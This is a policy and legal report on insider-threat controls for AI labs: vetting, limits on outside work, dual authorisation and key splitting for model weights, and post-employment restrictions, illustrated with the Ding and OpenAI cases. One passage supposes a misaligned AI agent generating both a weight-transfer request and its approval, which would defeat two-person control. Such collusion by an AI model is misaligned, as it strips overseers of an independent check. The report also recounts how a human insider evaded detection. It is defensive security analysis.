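The answers staff give are also personal data. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of larger businesses the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the data their employer holds about them. Since 2024 the Act has also classed citizenship and immigration status as sensitive information. A lab should assume that Ewa can ask to see much of her own file, and write its notes knowing she may read them.

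The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts labs further. A lab needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and may collect only the data that use requires. Ewa's signature would rarely count as free consent, because she could lose her access if she refused. The lab would need extra justification to record ethnic origin or political opinions, and it could process criminal records only where the law specifically allowed it. If Ewa reported a classmate, the lab would normally have to tell the classmate that it held their data. The UK has its own version of these rules.

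UK law restricts nationality discrimination more strictly than US law does. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a London lab that kept Anders away from the weights because he was Danish would be discriminating directly, and a good business reason would not excuse it. The Act exempts proportionate measures to safeguard national security, but the lab would have to show that its policy qualified. EU free movement law protects citizens of other member states from nationality discrimination at work, but gives American or Chinese nationals much less protection.

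### Safer questions for everyone in a tier

A lab is on firmer ground if it asks everyone at SenL-3 and above the same questions, about conduct and conflicts of interest.

| Riskier question | Safer question for the whole tier |
|---|---|
| Where were you born? | Has any government, military or state-owned body paid you, or offered to, in the past five years? |
| Do you have family in China? | Does anyone close to you work for a foreign government or military, or for a competing lab? |
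| How often do you go home? | Will you take a work device abroad, or meet anyone there to discuss your research? |
| Which country are you loyal to? | Has anyone pressed you for information about your work, or threatened you or your family? |
| Which of your friends are foreign? | Do you owe money or a favour to anyone who might want access to our systems? |

An American whose brother works for a rival lab would have to answer yes to the second question, while someone from abroad whose brother is a dentist could answer no. People with relatives overseas will still file more reports in response to questions about governments, so the lab should write down why each question matters for the tier and apply the same standard to similar answers.

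Questions about citizenship belong in a separate export check. A lab can ask people whose jobs involve controlled technology whether they are US persons and, if not, which citizenship or permanent residence they obtained most recently. Covington recommends that a compliance officer outside human resources review the documents and report only whether the person needs a licence. Harrow could handle foreign ties similarly. Its security team would tell Ewa's manager what Ewa may access, and the manager would never see the list of her relatives.

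## How far can a lab restrict outside work?

A private lab in the United States can restrict its staff's outside work much more easily than their work after they leave. Employees already owe their employer loyalty, so a rule against advising a competitor in their spare time largely restates an existing duty. Detecting violations is harder than imposing the rule. Google's contract with Linwei Ding, a software engineer, prohibited competing businesses, but he ran one in China for about seven months before Google found out.

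### What a second job puts at risk

Ewa, the researcher at the invented lab Harrow, advises a start-up on Fridays. If she owns shares in it, she may gain more by giving her best ideas to the start-up than to Harrow.

Even if she is scrupulous, the start-up pays her to talk about subjects close to her work, and she may not notice when an answer includes something secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated recruitment and other human routes to a lab's insights as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

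Harrow may also object to the source of the start-up's money. In an extreme case outside AI, Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A rule about second jobs might not cover a sale like that, so a lab should ask about outside payments as well as jobs.

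Finally, Ewa may come to depend on the money. If the fee covers part of her mortgage, she will find it harder to quit when the start-up's questions become too specific. A one-off lecture fee creates much less of this pressure than a monthly retainer.

### From disclosure to a full ban

The least restrictive rule requires only disclosure. Ewa tells Harrow about the work and Harrow can object, but by then she may already have started. Under a prior approval rule, she has to wait for permission. Harrow would then need published criteria and a deadline for its answer, or cautious managers could block harmless work by never replying.

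A list of barred employers is stricter about the companies on it, but it can be less of a burden on staff who want to work elsewhere, because they don't need to ask permission. Such lists go out of date quickly, though. For example, a list drawn up in 2022 could not have included Ding's own company, because he hadn't founded it yet.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes an employment agreement that every Google employee had to sign. The agreement prohibited any other job or business that directly related to Google's current or planned business, or that otherwise conflicted with its interests. This is firm evidence that a major AI developer has limited outside work, but the same limit applied to all employees, whatever their level of access.

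A full ban on outside work is the easiest rule to understand, but a researcher who teaches an evening class would be breaking it and would have a reason to hide the class. A lab could reasonably impose a ban on a few well-paid custodians, but it would probably lose researchers if it extended the ban to them.

The SL5 Standard limits outside work from SenL-3 upwards without choosing among these rules. Harrow could combine them like this:

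| Activity | Main worry | Ewa (SenL-3) | Ruth (SenL-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a start-up | Divided loyalty and leaks | Approval if it works on AI, otherwise disclosure | No AI companies; approval for others |
| University post | Students and co-authors expect open discussion | Approval | Approval for teaching only |
| Open-source work | Publishing a secret in code | Approval for projects close to her job | Approval for any AI or security project |
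| Investing | A stake in a competitor, or shares as disguised pay | Disclosure of stakes in private AI companies | Approval before buying such stakes |
| Foreign talent programme | Payment for passing on research | Banned | Banned |

The university post is the hardest to judge. Teaching an introductory course would put little at risk, but if Ewa supervised a doctoral student on the topic she works on at Harrow, she would have to choose between helping the student and keeping Harrow's secrets. The university may also claim rights to what she invents there, so Harrow should read her university contract before approving the post.

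Open-source work is often unpaid, so a rule about "employment" may miss it. Harrow also has to separate permission to do the work from ownership of the result. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code stops employers from claiming inventions that staff make entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or secrets. But it doesn't protect inventions related to the employer's business or research, which would include much of what an AI researcher builds at home.

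Ordinary index funds can be exempt from the investment rule, since nobody can do much for a competitor by owning a tiny part of it through a fund. Shares in a private start-up are different, because the start-up may be giving them to Ewa in return for advice.

US prosecutors say Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research funds or laboratory space to researchers abroad in exchange for passing their knowledge to China. A lab could ban any arrangement on those terms, whichever government offers it. The ban would cover an American who joined such a programme, but not a Chinese researcher who had only won a prize at home.

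### Linwei Ding's two companies

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains its AI models. According to the Department of Justice, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022. He copied the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

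The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of chips together, the software that manages them, and a custom network card. The seven categories of trade secret in the case concerned this infrastructure, not model weights.

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. The pay was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He went to China that October and stayed for five months, taking part in fundraising meetings for Rongshu. Investors heard that he owned 20% of the company, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

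By the end of May 2023, he had founded a second company, Zhisuan, and was acting as its chief executive. It planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to his job at Google. In November he pitched the company at a Beijing investor conference run by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that was taking a 7% stake in it. A company document from that month told colleagues that they "just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. In December he prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He never told Google about either company.

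Google first caught him after he uploaded more files to another personal account on December 2, 2023, while in China. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the companies. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

Google learned of the Beijing pitch around December 29. It cut off Ding's access, searched his past network activity and found the older uploads. Its cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

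In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts for lack of evidence but left the trade-secret convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

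Timing was a large part of the problem. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria doubted that Ding's dealings in the autumn of 2023 could prove what he had intended when he uploaded the files that spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Chhabria later found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to his decision as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

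On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (IANS, 2026). Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

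### What a disclosure duty would have caught

If Ding had disclosed the Rongshu offer in June 2022, Google could have refused permission and checked his recent activity. He had been uploading files for only a few weeks by then. But he was very unlikely to disclose the offer while secretly copying files, and he also broke a stricter promise, signed in 2019, not to take on any competing work.

A yearly declaration would have made him lie in writing, perhaps more than once. That would have given Google another ground for removing him, but only after it discovered the lie. The employment agreement already gave Google sufficient grounds.

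Checking for outside work would have helped more. Ding presented Zhisuan to a room of investors, and Google found out five weeks later. A lab could search company registers and conference programmes for the names of staff with the most access, although common names and foreign-language records would make this slow. These searches would be practical for 50 people but much less so for 5,000.

Google's best opportunity to discover the thefts was on December 8, when it knew that Ding had moved files to a personal account. Its records already contained the older uploads, which it found when it searched his history three weeks later. If the investigator had asked about outside businesses and run that search at once, Google would have known about the thefts before Ding resigned. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning,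 which would be after he signed an assurance that he had deleted everything.

A disclosure duty is more useful with people who intend to follow it. Ewa might not realise that her start-up's new product competes with Harrow until someone at Harrow asks about it. Cases like hers rarely reach a court, so the Ding case can't show how often disclosure prevents a problem.

### The government model

The US government treats outside work as a standard concern when deciding who may hold a security clearance. Guideline L of its adjudicative guidelines (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017, covers paid or voluntary service for a foreign government, organisation or national. It also covers service for any body, foreign or domestic, that analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Failing to report an outside activity when required is a separate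 concern.

Under Guideline L, it counts in a person's favour if a security office finds that the outside activity poses no conflict. It also counts in their favour if they stopped the activity once told that there was a conflict, which leaves room for someone who made a mistake and corrected it.

The Defense Department has a more detailed procedure for people with access to "sensitive compartmented information", mostly classified material about intelligence sources and methods. Its *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012, last amended September 2020) says staff must report relevant outside work in writing before they accept it. They read the rule when they first get access and hear it again in yearly training.

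If outside work raises doubts about whether someone will protect the information, a security officer warns them that they may lose their access if they continue, and gives them a chance to stop. If they stop, they can usually keep their access. They can also choose to continue the outside work and give up their access.

A lab could copy this procedure almost unchanged, but it would have to replace the subjects on the government's list, since work for an institute that publishes on foreign affairs poses little risk to a training recipe. Harrow's list might cover organisations that train AI models, design AI chips or invest in companies that do either.

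### What US law allows

Most US states let an employer dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and the law seldom protects second jobs. Washington State, where Microsoft is based, is a partial exception. Since 2020 it has generally barred employers from forbidding second jobs to people who earn less than twice the state minimum wage, but few lab researchers would earn that little.

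California is the most important state for labs, and its courts apply the state's ban on non-competes only to work after employment ends. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), employees had promised not to compete with their employer while they worked for it, then competed with it through their own company. They argued that the ban made the promise void. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the ban doesn't affect limits on what people do while still employed.

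In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), California's Supreme Court held that company officers may make some preparations to compete before they resign, and that they don't always have to disclose them. This gives a lab good reason to have a written disclosure rule. Otherwise, Ewa could set up a company and look for investors, and might not have to warn Harrow.

Staff might also rely on section 96(k) of California's Labor Code, which lets the state's Labor Commissioner pursue lost wages for people whose employers punish them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that the section creates no new rights and only offers a way to enforce rights that the state constitution already recognises. The protection is therefore narrower than the section's literal wording, which could cover almost any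 legal side job.

A related provision, section 98.6, helps employers more directly. It leaves room for contracts that require applicants to avoid conduct in direct conflict with the employer's essential business interests, if a breach would substantially disrupt its operations. A lab would have a good argument that advising a competing lab meets that test, but a poor one that teaching weekend yoga classes does. *Techno Lite* doesn't settle whether a California employer can ban second jobs unrelated to its business, so a rule that specifies the prohibited conflicts is safer than a ban on all outside work.

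### What UK and EU law allow

English law also implies a duty of loyalty during employment, which can cover spare time. In *Hivac v. Park Royal Scientific Instruments* (1946), skilled workers who made miniature valves for hearing aids worked on Sundays for a competitor of their employer. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction against the competitor without proof that the workers had passed on secrets.

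The duty depends on the job. In *Nova Plastics v. Froggatt* (1982), the Employment Appeal Tribunal sided with an odd-job man dismissed for working for a competitor in his spare time, since that work did his employer no real harm. The two cases fit a tiered agreement well, because a London lab could forbid Ewa to advise a competitor but would find it much harder to justify the same rule for a cleaner.

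Exclusivity clauses stop people from working for anyone else. UK law limits them mainly to protect low-paid workers. Since May 2015, they have been unenforceable in zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. In December 2022, the government extended the protection to people whose contracts guarantee them no more than the lower earnings limit, then £123 a week. These rules wouldn't normally protect a researcher, but they could protect a part-time contractor who labels data.

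EU law is stricter about blanket bans. A 2019 directive, which member states had to apply from August 2022, generally stops employers from forbidding staff to work for others outside their agreed hours. Member states may allow restrictions on objective grounds, including business confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab in Dublin or Paris should therefore explain in writing which objective ground justifies each restriction.

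### Why loss of access is the easiest remedy

A warning may be enough for someone who forgot to file a form. Dismissal is straightforward in most of the United States but riskier in the UK, where an employee who has worked there long enough can challenge it as unfair.

Damages are the hardest to obtain, because the employer normally has to prove what it lost. In *University of Nottingham v. Fishel* (2000), the High Court in England found that an embryologist had broken his contract by working for clinics abroad without permission. The university couldn't recover damages for that breach, because it couldn't show that his outside work had caused it a loss. A lab would face the same difficulty if Ewa advised a start-up without permission and the lab couldn't prove that she had revealed anything.

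Criminal law won't fill the gap either. At the start of Ding's trial, his lawyer told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The prosecution had to prove that he stole trade secrets, not just that he held undisclosed jobs.

Harrow can remove Ewa's access the same afternoon, without a court and without proof of any loss. It can also restore her access if she drops the work or turns out to have done nothing wrong. This makes it easier to act on a suspicion, but it also increases the risk of treating someone unfairly. The Department of Defense requires written reasons when it formally suspends access. Before a final decision, it gives people 45 days to reply and lets them bring a lawyer at their own expense. Harrow could offer a shorter process, with an appeal to someone outside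 Ewa's management chain.

Removing access can't recover what someone has already taken. Cutting Ding off on December 8 would not have stopped him from downloading files from his own cloud account. Losing access is also much harsher for a custodian than for a researcher. Ewa could move to less sensitive research, but Ruth's whole job is looking after the weights. In the UK, Ruth might argue that losing access amounted to dismissal, so a London lab should make access an express condition of a custodian's job and agree in advance what other work it would offer her.

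## What does an employee accept under dual authorisation?

An employee who agrees to dual authorisation accepts that they can't carry out certain actions alone, however senior they are. The lab's systems enforce the rule whether or not the employee has signed the agreement.

The signature is still useful because colleagues can help each other get round dual authorisation. In the Google case, someone scanned Linwei Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. A custodian could lend a password, approve a request without reading it, or split a large copy into pieces too small to need approval. The acknowledgement that Thiergart and colleagues introduce at SenL-4 would be most useful if it listed acts like these and the signer promised not to commit them.

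### One transfer of weights

Each lab decides which actions need two people. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian.

Suppose Harrow, the invented lab, wants a copy of its best model at a second data centre. Ruth, the custodian, files a request that gives the file, the destination, the reason and the hours when she will make the copy. Daniel, another custodian, checks it against records that Ruth doesn't control, such as the second site's delivery schedule. His approval covers only that request, so Ruth has to ask again if she changes the destination.

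Harrow encrypts the stored weights and splits the key between Ruth and Daniel. Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 99, say 41. Harrow gives Ruth a random number, 68, and gives Daniel 73. These add up to 141, and dropping the hundreds leaves 41. Ruth learns nothing about the key from her 68, because every key is still equally likely. Real keys are much longer but can be split the same way. Harrow should combine the two shares only inside a tamper-resistant device that never displays the result. Otherwise, Ruth and Daniel would both know the whole key after their first transfer.

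Thiergart and colleagues also accept an approval workflow, in which software waits for a second person's consent. The workflow is easier to run, but an administrator may be able to switch it off, so changing it should also require two people.

The copy may have to leave on a physical drive, because the SL5 Standard caps how much data can flow out of a "Weight Enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights. Anything above the cap travels on encrypted media. The system logs who asked, who approved and what they copied. Someone who took no part in the transfer then compares the log with the request and confirms that the copy arrived and that nobody kept the drive. Neither Ruth nor Daniel should be able to edit the log.

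### Two people in the room

Two-person integrity applies the idea of dual authorisation to places. In the SL5 Standard's most secure areas, called "Red Zones", two authorised people must always be present, and anyone below SenL-5, including a vendor, needs an escort. Each entrance has two interlocking doors with sensors, so an employee can't hold one open to let someone else in.

The wording doesn't make clear whether an escorted visitor counts as the second person. If Ruth escorts Ewa, the researcher, into a Red Zone to look at a fault, two people are in the room, but only Ruth could be there unescorted. On a strict reading, Daniel has to come too, so the repair takes three people. The strict reading is safer because, without Daniel, only Ewa could catch Ruth stealing, and Ewa may not know what theft looks like in a server room.

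### Nuclear weapons and the internet's root key

The US military has long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a Sandia National Laboratories report, covers the history of the practice and its use in modern industry. A lab should also require that both people can recognise a wrong step, because an approver who can't tell a routine backup from a theft adds very little protection.

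Nuclear agencies also keep checking the staff themselves. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, created under a 2004 federal regulation, covers staff with access to nuclear weapons and the most dangerous nuclear materials. They generally need a high-level clearance, yearly reviews by their supervisor and medical staff, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. They must also report signs that they or a certified colleague may have become unreliable.

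A private lab could adopt the supervisor's review and the reporting duty, but not the clearance. The medical checks would also be difficult to adopt, because under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 an employer can generally require existing staff to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The internet's root signing key is a closer precedent, because a private body looks after it. Computers use the key to check that the top level of the internet's address system is genuine. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key under a contract from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. At least three of a site's seven "crypto officers", who are volunteers from the wider internet community, have to take part before the device holding the key will work.

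People carry out most of the work on the key by hand. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) therefore warns that neglecting vetting would jeopardise two-person integrity and dual control. Anyone who could materially affect the key counts as a "Trusted Person". PTI checks their criminal record, references and finances before they start and at least every five years, as far as their country's law allows. The SL5 Standard calls for much more frequent repeat checks on custodians.

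PTI considers rejecting anyone convicted of a crime committed with a computer, or anyone who doesn't make a good-faith effort to disclose such matters. Rejection isn't automatic, and human resources must first discuss any worrying result with the person. Staff and contractors sign a secrecy agreement before they begin. Applicants for trusted roles also sign a declaration that, among other things, nobody has investigated them for fraud or theft in the past fifteen years. Contractors who haven't passed the checks can enter the secure facilities only if a Trusted Person directly supervises them.

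The policy contains no foreign contact rule and no limit on outside work. The volunteers live in different countries and have other employers, which probably makes it harder for one government or manager to pressure enough of them at once. A lab can't easily copy this, since its custodians work for the same company and often for the same manager. PTI's experience is still a reason to think that a lab that must choose between controls should start with shared control and vetting. The comparison is limited because the root key is used on a few planned occasions a year, while a lab's staff work with weights every day.

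### How much safer are two custodians than one?

Suppose Harrow has 20 custodians and each has an independent 1% chance, chosen only for illustration, of being compromised. The chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18%. Harrow would face that 18% risk if any custodian could copy the weights alone.

If each of 20 custodians independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that none is compromised is 0.99^20, or 81.8%, and the chance that exactly one is compromised is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19, or 16.5%. That leaves a chance of about 1.7% that two or more are compromised. Requiring two custodians instead of one therefore cuts the risk from 18.2% to 1.7%, a factor of about 11.

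That result depends on the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Situation | Chance that someone can get the weights out |
|---|---|
| One custodian can act alone | 18% |
| Two custodians must agree | 1.7% |
| One custodian must agree with anyone from a pool of the other custodians and 80 SenL-4 staff | 11% |
| Two custodians must agree, but a lone recruit has a one in five chance of bringing in a second | 5% |
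| Two custodians must agree, but honest ones wrongly approve one bad request in ten | 3.3% |
| The same, if the thief can try ten times | 12% |
| Three custodians must agree | 0.1% |

The third row matters most for the SL5 Standard, which requires only one of the two people to be a custodian. If SenL-4 staff are as likely as custodians to be compromised, a dishonest custodian has many potential accomplices. Harrow could avoid most of this added risk by requiring two custodians for any action that moves weights out of their enclave. It could still accept a SenL-4 approver for lesser actions.

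Dual authorisation is weaker when one party can influence both custodians, because their failures are no longer independent. A foreign service that has recruited one custodian can ask which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company, then try to recruit one of them as the second approver. The same problem arises inside the lab if one executive can order both custodians to approve.

Who picks the approver also matters. If Ruth is compromised and can choose, she needs only one dishonest person among her 19 colleagues, and there is a 17% chance of at least one. If the system picks at random, the chance that she gets a dishonest approver is 1% per request. NIST's notes on dual authorisation suggest rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and random selection would make it harder still.

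Careless approval is probably a more common problem than collusion. In August 2007, a US Air Force crew unknowingly flew six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after several people had skipped required checks. Someone who approves 30 legitimate requests a week may well stop reading them. A lab can measure this by occasionally submitting a false request that should be rejected, provided the agreement tells staff to expect such tests.

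AI agents could make the problem worse. If Ruth's agent writes the request and Daniel's agent, running on the same model, approves it, one flaw or one misaligned model could produce both the request and the approval. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leave specific measures against them to later versions. An agreement can at least require the approver to make the decision personally.

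### Delay, emergencies and small teams

If Harrow's staff make 40 requests a week and wait half an hour for each, they lose up to 20 hours, though most can do something else in the meantime. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes more staff time. A week has 168 hours, so one room needs 336 staff hours, or more than eight full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness.

A small team may not have a second person available. If Harrow had three custodians and each were unreachable a fifth of the time, about 10% of the time it couldn't form a pair. With six, the figure would fall to about 0.2%. But each added custodian is another person who could be compromised. Cutting the team from 20 to ten would reduce the chance of two compromised custodians from 1.7% to 0.4%.

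NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public safety needs an immediate response. A sensible rule for a lab would let one person stop something but require two to start it again. Ruth could then cut off a server that was leaking data without waiting for Daniel. She could also abuse this power to disrupt a training run, but the lab can usually resume a run from a saved copy, whereas it can't recover stolen weights. Deleting weights should need two people, because that loss can also be permanent.

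### The recorder at OpenAI

Dual authorisation does not protect against eavesdropping. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. People often discussed unpublished research and product plans in that room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On October 9, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

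The room had no camera when the device was placed there, around September 28. According to the complaint, other cameras had shown Alfozan nearby about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reported that the company said it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI dismissed him.

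Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors said the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's one-way tickets home, and that a Saudi military official later rebooked the tickets. His lawyer said the official was a relative by marriage.

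On November 24, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defence says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors object to the suggestion that their investigation is over. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

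If the allegation is true, no approval rule for weights would have applied, because planting a recorder doesn't involve a request to any system. Two-person integrity might have helped, since someone without authority would have needed an escort to enter. But the SL5 Standard defines its zones mainly around computers and stored information, so a meeting room with no network path to protected information could fall outside the Red Zone, even if the conversations in it are secret. To protect insights as well as weights, a lab would have to extend the stricter rules to such rooms.

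Even then, the people invited to the meeting would walk out remembering what they had heard.

### Refusing to approve, and answering for a colleague

An approver who can't comfortably say no provides little security. Daniel may be junior to Ruth, or may need her approval for his own work the next day. The agreement should therefore let him refuse any request he doesn't understand, without proving that anything is wrong. It should also bar anyone from ordering him to approve, and promise that a refusal in good faith won't affect his pay or position.

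Harrow also has to decide what happens after he refuses. If Ruth can quietly ask someone else, she can keep trying until she finds a careless colleague, as in the table's ten-attempt row. The system should show each new approver any earlier refusal and send disputed requests to a security officer outside Ruth's team. The officer can also deal with an approver who blocks legitimate work out of caution or spite.

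Approvers will also want to know whether they are to blame if the colleague turns out to be a thief. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't address this. The fairest rule is to hold Daniel responsible for his own check, not for Ruth's theft. If he followed the procedure and she deceived him with a convincing forgery, he should face no penalty. If he approved without reading, Harrow could retrain him or remove his access, depending on how often he had done it. PTI similarly scales its sanctions to the frequency and severity of the breach.

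But if Daniel knowingly helped Ruth, he could be prosecuted even if she made the copy, because conspiring to steal trade secrets is itself a crime under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

A clause making careless approvers pay for the loss would encourage them to refuse everything or hide their mistakes, and no employee could cover the value of a leading model. Harrow would also find it hard to enforce in California, where section 2802 of the Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses that staff incur in doing their jobs. English law gives employees less protection. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that an employer could recover damages from a careless employee. A London lab that wants approvers to admit mistakes quickly should promise in the agreement not to sue them for honest ones.

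## What can a lab forbid after someone leaves?

In California, a lab can hold former employees to secrecy and make them return its files, but it can't stop them from joining a competitor. In London, it probably can stop them for some months if it drafts the contract carefully. Thiergart and colleagues don't spell out the SL5 Standard's restrictions for departing custodians, so a lab that adopts the standard has to work out what its local courts would enforce.

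### From secrecy to a ban on foreign employers

| Restriction, from weakest to strongest | What it protects | How long it is likely to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Anything confidential the person learned | Until the information is public or out of date |
| Return of materials and exit interview | Files, devices and passwords | Mostly the last weeks of the job |
| Notice of a new job | The lab's chance to check for copying and remind the person of their duties | About a year |
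| Publication review | Insights that might slip into a paper or talk | Until the insights are public |
| Paid garden leave | Recent insights and plans | Three to twelve months |
| Non-compete | The same, without the lab having to prove a leak | Six to twelve months |
| Ban on foreign-controlled employers | Whatever a foreign state might want | Possibly years |

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, describes one lab's exit terms in detail. Every employee promises secrecy during and after the job. When they leave, they must return all confidential material, hand over a copy of anything on their personal devices, delete it there, and let the company check the deletion. The company can also make them sign a certificate that they have complied. These terms don't vary with access: the lab requires the same form of agreement from each employee.

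Requiring staff who leave to report a new job doesn't stop them from taking it, but it helps the lab decide whose recent downloads to check first. Publication review is a greater burden, because a researcher who had to submit every paper to a former employer would struggle to work anywhere else. A lab should therefore limit the review to topics where the researcher knew its secrets, and set itself a deadline for finishing it.

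Garden leave and a non-compete both keep someone away from competitors. On garden leave, the person is still employed and paid, and still owes the employer loyalty. A non-compete applies after the job ends, often without pay.

A ban on working for foreign-controlled employers covers different companies than a non-compete does. It would let a custodian join a domestic rival but not a foreign chip maker that trains no models. The ban also needs a definition of control, since Google DeepMind, for example, is a London company with an American parent. It would affect staff from abroad most, because it could stop them from working in their home country.

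### How quickly the secrets age

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure that the computing power language models needed for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This rate gives a rough idea of how long a training insight matters. Suppose Ewa, the researcher at the invented lab Harrow, knows a technique that halves the computing power needed. At the cited rate, a competitor without the technique would reach the same efficiency through other advances in eight months. After a year it would need about 35% of the computing power it needed at the start, and after four years less than 2%.

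This average supports a restriction of six to twelve months much better than one of four years, but it covers a period that ended in 2023, and progress may well be faster now. An insight can also be combined with later advances, so it stays useful until competitors discover it themselves or find a replacement.

Some of what a custodian knows stays sensitive longer than the rest. On the day Ruth, one of Harrow's custodians, leaves, the lab can change the keys and passwords she used. It can't easily change the layout of the building, and the names of the other custodians will interest a foreign recruiter for as long as those people keep their jobs. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability.

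### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at an accounting firm, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he wouldn't do similar work for clients he had served there, and that for a year he wouldn't solicit clients of his old office. He could have worked for anyone else, but the state's Supreme Court still held the restrictions invalid and refused to create an exception for narrow ones.

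Since January 2024, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) has required courts to apply *Edwards* broadly and void employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless an exception in the same chapter applies. Those exceptions mainly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership, and none concerns security, so even a six-month non-compete limited to five custodians would be void.

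Lawyers sometimes refer to an exception for trade secrets. *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited*, a guide from California's chamber of commerce, describes non-competes as invalid unless they are necessary to protect trade secrets. The court in *Edwards* left open whether the exception applies, and a year later the Court of Appeal doubted in *Dowell v. Biosense Webster* that it still existed. The 2024 wording makes the exception harder to defend. A lab would be unwise to rely on it, especially since a failed attempt can now bring penalties.

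California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* makes it unlawful even to put a void non-compete in a contract. Employers also had to notify affected staff, including former staff employed after January 1, 2022, in writing by February 14, 2024 that their non-competes were void. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to a guide by the legal software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). Section 16600.5, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), lets employees and job applicants sue for damages or a court order and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

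A lab with offices in several places therefore can't use the same custodian agreement in all of them and rely on California's courts to ignore the clauses that don't apply there. If the full terms of the SL5 Standard call for a non-compete at SenL-5, a San Francisco lab would have to delete that clause before asking anyone to sign.

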